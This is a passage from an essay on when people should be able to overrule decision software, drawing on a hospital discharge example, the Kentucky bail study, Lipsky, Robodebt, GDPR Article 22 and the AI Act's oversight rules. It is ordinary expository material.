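To find the share that written criteria can capture, they compared how far each method's accuracy exceeded 0.5, the level of chance. For the short stories described earlier, the calculation is

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.79 − 0.5) = 57%

With the more cautious figure of 0.73 for the trained model, the share rises to 72%.

Somebody might object that the researchers just hadn't thought of enough criteria. They estimated the value of the missing ones with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every fish in a new catch already has a tag, few untagged fish are left in the lake. Similarly, if each new round of searching mostly turns up criteria that the researchers already have, there are probably few left to find. They estimated the value of the missing criteria as

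G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the accuracy gained in the last round and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If 10% were new and they added 0.009, the missing criteria would add about 0.001. This assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up early. For the short stories, going from eight criteria to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

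Even in mathematics, automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer people would accept to questions they had asked on a website. The checks had an accuracy of at most 0.55, while criteria written in words, such as having no hidden assumptions, reached about 0.65. One likely reason is that several answers to a question are often correct, and people then choose the clearest.

Written criteria alone predicted success less accurately than a trained model. When the two selected different papers from a group, the model's selection became highly cited 4.4 times as often as the criteria's. For stories, the ratio was 1.5. However, the model may have learned to predict popularity rather than quality.

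The model's success also depended on an enormous number of recorded human choices, whereas a hospital ward might have only a few hundred difficult discharges a year for a model to learn from.

Writing more rules may not help people either. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applying the same code disagreed 60% of the time about identical conditions. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement.

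### Several reasons for the same route

A driver always delivers to a bakery before the school next door. She may want to avoid parents dropping off their children, or the bakery's loading bay may be free only before ten. She may also just be following Amazon's plan. All three explanations fit a year of term-time deliveries, but they predict different things for the school holidays.

Many different accounts of how an expert thinks will fit any finite set of observations, and a transcript leaves out whatever the expert saw but didn't mention. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) accept that these limits apply to their own company's software, which learns by watching a professional at work.

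More data of the same kind would not solve this, since a second year of term-time routes would fit the three explanations equally well. Data from different conditions would help, as would the computed routes that Amazon did not release. A more capable model might produce the right explanation, because it has information about schools and bakeries. But someone would still have to check that explanation by asking the driver, or by changing the plan to see what she does.

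If nothing changes, a program that puts the bakery first will be right whichever explanation is true. The explanation matters when the bakery gets a new loading bay, or when someone wants to know whether the driver's habit is worth copying.

### Facts with a short life

Suppose roadworks close a street for three days, and a routing program needs two days of detours before it learns to avoid the street. The lesson is then useful for only one day. If the program could learn from two vans that turned round on the first morning, it would help every later driver. Faster data would remove much of this limit, and a more capable model could need fewer examples or read the council's notice in advance. But a person or sensor still has to come across an unannounced change before the program can learn of it.

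Experts' methods change too. Weber and Taneja give three possible reasons why software stops matching the expert it learned from: the expert may have changed her approach, the software may have got worse, or people's idea of good work may have shifted. In the first case the software needs new examples, while in the second an engineer should restore an earlier version. All three look like a growing number of corrections, so collecting more data isn't enough to tell them apart.

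A lack of corrections can also mislead, because it may mean either that the software is doing well or that the person checking it has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja suggest planting occasional errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

### People who know they are being watched

A driver who has found a quiet place to park has a reason not to report it, since twenty colleagues might start using it. Taylor's workers similarly hid how fast they could work, because their employer would have cut their piece rate. An expert support agent may also hesitate to supply the examples that make her replaceable, unless the company pays her for them or promises to keep employing her.

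Even people with nothing to hide may behave differently when they know researchers are observing them. Spangher and colleagues note that people being observed tend to give the preferences they can put into words, which a checklist could already capture. Their study therefore used votes and decisions that people had made for their own purposes. Wellspring similarly used photographs that drivers were already taking, though drivers who know what the photographs reveal may start to take them differently.

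Collecting more of the same data would not remove this problem, because the new examples would be distorted in the same way. A more capable model might detect that a driver's account doesn't match her movements, but it can't learn a trick that she never uses while anyone is watching. The remedy is mostly to give people a reason to share what they know and some say in how the organisation uses it. Weber and Taneja add that watching a coaching session or a medical consultation also requires a lawful basis and respect for the rights of the client or patient.

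### Where the next experts learn

Software that learns from experts needs a supply of experts, and people usually become experts by doing simpler work alongside someone more skilled. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), the economist Enrique Ide models what happens when machines take over some of that simpler work. In his model, each novice works for one expert and becomes equally skilled. The best experts train several novices each, so their methods spread.

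Suppose an excellent lawyer with a skill of 10 employs four novices, and a mediocre one with a skill of 6 can't afford any. Software then does half of the routine work. The excellent lawyer now needs only two novices, and the mediocre one hires the other two. All four still have jobs, and the two firms together produce more. But two of the novices now learn from the mediocre lawyer, so the next generation's average skill is 8 instead of 10.

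The two novices who lost their places would pay to stay with the better lawyer, because the training would raise their later earnings. But they have no savings, and a bank won't lend against skills it can't repossess. The most they can offer is free work, which the software has made less valuable. Ide shows that the resulting loss to later generations can outweigh the immediate gain in output.

It needn't happen, though. If the software also saves the excellent lawyer enough time to take on twice as many cases, she will need four novices again. With three times as many cases she would train six, and her methods would spread faster than before. New kinds of work that need junior staff would also help.

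The evidence is still early. Ide cites several studies in which junior workers in occupations more exposed to AI have had worse employment outcomes than other workers. This fits his account, but the studies don't show who the affected workers went on to learn from. Reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them are only anecdotal.

The customer-support study suggests that the assistant can partly replace mentors, since agents kept some of their gains when it was down. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the best agents increasingly followed its suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If these agents stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer new examples to learn from.

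More data from today's experts would preserve what they know now, but it would not train anyone to handle a product that comes out in five years. More capable models could make this problem worse by taking over more of the work that novices learn from. Where models can be trained against a reliable test, such as whether a repair works, they would depend less on human examples, so the shortage of new experts could matter less. A hospital ward has no such test for whether an old man was ready to go home, so it will probably need experienced nurses for longer, and new nurses will need to work beside them.

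## Deciding who may overrule whom

As long as the ward needs experienced nurses, the hospital has to decide what happens when one of them disagrees with the discharge software. It could always let the nurse overrule the software, never allow it, or choose one of several options in between.

### From advice to automation

| Arrangement | Knowledge it uses | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only: a person decides after seeing a forecast | Everything the person knows, plus the forecast | Ignoring good advice, or misjudging how much it adds |
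| Default: the recommendation takes effect unless someone changes it | The record, plus whatever prompts someone to step in | Letting bad recommendations through |
| Override with stated reasons | The record, plus what people can put into words | Dropping sound hunches, or giving stock reasons |
| Override for certain people or cases only | The record, plus what those people know about those cases | Shutting out someone who has the missing fact |
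| Human input before the model runs | The record, plus observations that fit the form | Slanted entries, and missing late news |
| Deferral: the software passes uncertain cases to a person | The record for most cases, a person's knowledge for the rest | Confident mistakes that nobody reviews |
| Full automation | The record alone | Repeating the same mistake in every similar case |

Albright points out that studies in which algorithms outperform people compare full automation with no algorithm, although most real systems are between the two.

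If the software only advises, the old man's nurse can act on everything she knows, and on her unease. If its recommendation to send him home takes effect by default, she has to step in to stop it, and on a busy morning she might not get round to it.

A rule requiring her to state her reasons would let her act on the wife's death and the daughter's flu, but not on her unease, unless the hospital accepted "he looks wrong" as a reason. Anyone could write that about any patient, so the rule would then filter out very little.

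The hospital could instead limit overrides to nurses with more than a year's experience, since the Mayo Clinic's reviewers found that newer nurses' worries were right less often. But a new nurse may be the one who took the daughter's call, and under this rule that nurse couldn't make an override based on what the daughter said.

If nurses enter what they know before the software runs, the calculation can include the wife's death and a worry score of 3. It will miss news that arrives later, and nurses may slant their entries.

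Deferral would probably fail as a compromise in the old man's case. His record describes an ordinary hip patient who lives with his wife, so the software has no reason to be unsure about him. Deferral relies on the record to show that a case is unusual, so it can't catch a wrong record that looks ordinary.

There is another reason for software to withhold advice in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, suggest that a recommendation can draw people away from a good decision they would have made without it. Withholding advice where people tend to know better makes them decide for themselves.

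Full automation is cheap and consistent, and it suits decisions where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as reordering a common brake pad.

### When overriding pays

Suppose a correct override gains G compared with following the recommendation, and a wrong one costs L. If p is the share of overrides that are correct, overriding pays on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L).

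If a correct override on the ward saves five bed-days and a wrong one wastes two, overrides save bed-days overall when more than 2/7 of them, or about 29%, are correct. A nurse who is right in 30 of 100 overrides saves 150 bed-days and wastes 140, a net gain of 10, even though she is usually wrong. If she is right in only 25, she saves 125 and wastes 150.

Overriding also takes staff time. If that time is worth c per override, the threshold rises to (L + c) / (G + L), which is about 36% when c is half a bed-day.

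An average can hide overrides that the organisation would be better off without. Suppose a parts retailer's buyers make 100 overrides, and again each correct one gains 5 points and each wrong one loses 2. They are right about 28 of 40 new products and 9 of 60 old ones. Overall they are right 37% of the time, which is above the break-even rate of 29%, and the overrides gain 59 points. But overrides for new products gain 116 points, while those for old products lose 57. The retailer would nearly double its gain by allowing overrides only for new products.

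To use the rule, an organisation has to know which overrides were correct, and the hospital can't tell this from its own records. It could find out by acting on only a random half of the overrides, as the car-parts retailer did, but it would be hard to justify sending patients home when a nurse thinks it unsafe. It could more easily randomise only the cases in which the nurse has little confidence in her judgement, though the result would apply only to those cases.

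The rule also works only if people agree on the objective. Suppose a nurse keeps 100 patients in hospital for two extra days, 20 because they would otherwise have been readmitted and 80 because they were frightened of going home. A manager who counts only bed-days and readmissions will say that she was right 20% of the time and should stop. Someone who thinks a patient's fear is worth two bed-days may approve of all 100 decisions. Counting correct overrides can't settle this disagreement, because somebody first has to decide what counts as a gain, and the formula doesn't specify who should. Counting couldn't have settled the argument over Boston's school timetable for the same reason.

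### Authority that people don't use

A person can have the right to overrule a system but rarely be able to exercise that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who has formal authority but little information will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. A nurse who has to review 20 software recommendations in an hour has three minutes for each, so she may end up approving them in the same way.

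Albright's study of about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013 found that time isn't the only obstacle. A court officer would phone the judge within a day of an arrest and describe the case, and the judge would decide in a few minutes. The officer could mention whether a points-based checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override it by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

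The checklist didn't change, so judges got a recommendation but no new forecast. Yet lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. Some of this increase may have come from another part of the law, which required officers to mention the risk level every time. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases where they hadn't, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk threshold. For example, if judges had been lenient with 20 of every 100 such defendants, they would now be lenient with 26 to 28.

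Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made it less damaging for a judge to be wrong. Only lenient mistakes become public, and if the law recommended leniency, the judge can share the blame for them with the legislature.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 25% chance that a defendant will commit misconduct, and she would face 10 points of criticism if that happened. The expected criticism from leniency is then 2.5 points. The expected criticism from demanding money is 2 points, because people might complain about her jailing someone who couldn't pay. She therefore demands money. If the recommendation cuts the criticism for misconduct from 10 points to 6, the expected criticism from leniency falls to 1.5 points, and she lets the defendant go without paying even though her forecast hasn't changed.

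The data fit this account better than the idea that judges learned something new. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge would already have recognised as low-risk. But Albright did not observe blame directly. Some judges may instead have become more lenient because they thought an elected legislature was entitled to tell them what to aim for.

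The threshold for leniency was a political choice. The checklist gave up to 24 points, and the law recommended leniency for anyone with fewer than 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set the threshold at about 4 points, which the same forecasts could also have supported.

A recommendation to be strict could discourage leniency, because anyone who ignores it takes all the blame for a bad outcome. Albright cites a Milwaukee case in which a defendant with low bail killed someone, and the prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

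If a wrong override would bring a judge 9 points of criticism and a correct one would earn her 1 point of credit, she needs to be 90% sure before she overrides the recommendation, even if the public would be better off if she did so when she was only 29% sure. An organisation that wants people to use their authority to override therefore has to change what they risk by using it. For example, it could review a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as overrides, so that agreeing with the software is no longer the safe choice.

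### Policy made at the front desk

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of officials with discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied people who deal directly with the public, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court judges. Lipsky argued that the many small decisions these officials make, and the routines they develop to cope with their work, effectively become public policy. For example, a law may promise help to everyone who qualifies, but what a claimant gets depends on the official who handles the claim.

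Lipsky thought this discretion was partly unavoidable, because officials often face situations too complicated for written instructions and the public wants officials who can respond to the person in front of them. A police officer who enforced every law against everyone would have too much work, and the public would find it intolerable.

Lipsky also described how officials use their discretion when they have too many clients and too little time. They ration services by making people wait, concentrate on clients who are likely to succeed, and sort people by stereotype because it is quick. He blamed working conditions more than bad character. If he was right, an organisation can't assume that an override reflects knowledge of the case, since it may be a way of coping with the workload. If managers introduce software to save money and triple each official's caseload, staff may have no time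 for the kind of discretion Lipsky defended and fall back on these shortcuts.

Discretion can also defeat a policy that voters chose. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, analyse employment offices, where software recommends who should get training and an official decides. They distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who chooses the software to achieve some social goal, from the practical decision-maker, who handles the cases. If officials can override the software freely, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result. Limiting the number of overrides may not help much.

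Suppose a ministry has 200 training places for 1,000 jobseekers and wants half of them to go to people who look after children or relatives. The software recommends 100 carers and 100 others. Officials may change only 5% of the 1,000 recommendations, and they use all 50 changes to move 25 places from carers to other people. The carers' share falls from 50% to 37.5%, although officials accepted 95% of the recommendations. The officials may be prejudiced against carers, or they may know that the local course runs until six, when carers have to be at home. Tschiatschek and colleagues think officials need to know what the policy is for, because otherwise even someone who could predict every jobseeker's prospects perfectly might pursue the wrong goal.

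Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples, that automation moves discretion from the officials at the desk to the people who design the software, rather than removing it from the system as a whole. A designer who decides how to define "living alone" settles thousands of cases at once, usually without meeting any of the people concerned.

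### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Even if the software made better decisions on average than the nurse, there would be other reasons to give one or the other the final say.

One is accountability. A patient harmed by a bad decision can ask a nurse to explain it and hold her responsible, which he can't do with a program. But this works only if she really made the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If nurses spend three minutes approving each discharge, it would be more honest to hold the hospital responsible for the software.

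Equal treatment is usually an argument for the software, since its answers don't depend on who is on shift. But the software also gives a widower the same answer as a man whose wife is waiting at home, although the widower needs more help.

People also want a hearing before someone makes an important decision about them. A hearing is useful, since the old man could mention that his wife has died, but it also matters to people for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still thought the procedure fairer than did those who had no say, though less fair than did those who spoke in time. So a hearing can satisfy people without affecting the outcome, which is a reason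 to check whether officials ever change their minds after one.

The last consideration is whether employers all make the same mistakes. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, and each manager has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same software, and it has a 20% chance of misjudging her, that chance rises to 20%. Shared software can therefore shut good applicants out of a whole trade even if it is as accurate as the average manager.

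A government can make the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year to find those who had claimed too much in benefits. Someone who had no work for six months and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and to have hidden that income while claiming benefits. A caseworker with time to ask for payslips would have seen the problem. A Federal Court judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

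However, a shared error leaves a pattern that makes it easier to find, and once people have found it, they can correct it for everyone at once. If 400 caseworkers each have a different bad habit, they might do just as much damage without anyone ever noticing. The power to override protects people from a shared error only if those who use it can also report what they keep finding.

### What European law requires

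Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

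European data-protection authorities say that a company can't avoid the rule merely by having an employee click "approve", because the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Similarly, in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides on the loan.

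In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft of the member states' position appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that negotiations would begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December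 2026.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a law of 2024, puts a duty on the companies that supply AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders, schools and courts use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
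- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

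None of this is binding yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and the courts. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, which might include the discharge software. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards were late. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

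Article 14 of the AI Act gives people the means to overrule a system but doesn't require anyone to show that they use it well. Knowing about automation bias may also do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers neglects other causes of over-reliance, namely the system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, if a nurse has only three minutes per patient, an on-screen warning doesn't give the nurse more time to check the system's advice.

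### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green argued that all the policies assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which experiments suggest they mostly can't.

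If Green is right, a promise of human oversight gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a system too flawed to run by itself, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When that person misses one, the public blames the person and the system stays in use. Green would therefore require the agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision in question and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public would review this evidence before the agency could use the system.

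Some of the evidence supports him. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with an algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16, but that is a demanding test because they had to beat both alternatives. If the ward's nurses now decide alone, the software is worth having as long as it improves their decisions, even if the software alone would do better.

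The best reply to Green is that people often oversee algorithms badly because organisations design the arrangement badly, and organisations can change the design. McLaughlin and Spiess asked people online to make 25 hiring decisions with recommendations from one of several algorithms. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they follow advice only when they are unsure. They did better with it than people without help and better than any of the algorithms alone. The design might not work as well in a real company, because the applicants were imaginary and nobody had to defend a decision to a boss. But child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low while doing their real jobs, and they could do so because they had access to the original records.

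Green's evidence also has little bearing on the right to a hearing, which doesn't depend on officials being more accurate than software. A claimant can reasonably ask to explain her payslips to somebody, even if that person will sometimes make the wrong decision.

Much of this reply is compatible with Green's proposal, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and doesn't rule out finding it. The remaining dispute is whether oversight rules lead organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose the discharge software would wrongly send 40 patients home each year, and nurses who could override it would catch ten of those mistakes. If the hospital would have bought the software anyway, the override spares ten patients a year. But suppose the board approved the purchase only because nurses could step in, and nurses deciding alone would have made 15 such mistakes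 a year. Relying on oversight has then doubled the mistakes from 15 to 30. Green's proposal would require the board to see an estimate of those figures before it voted.
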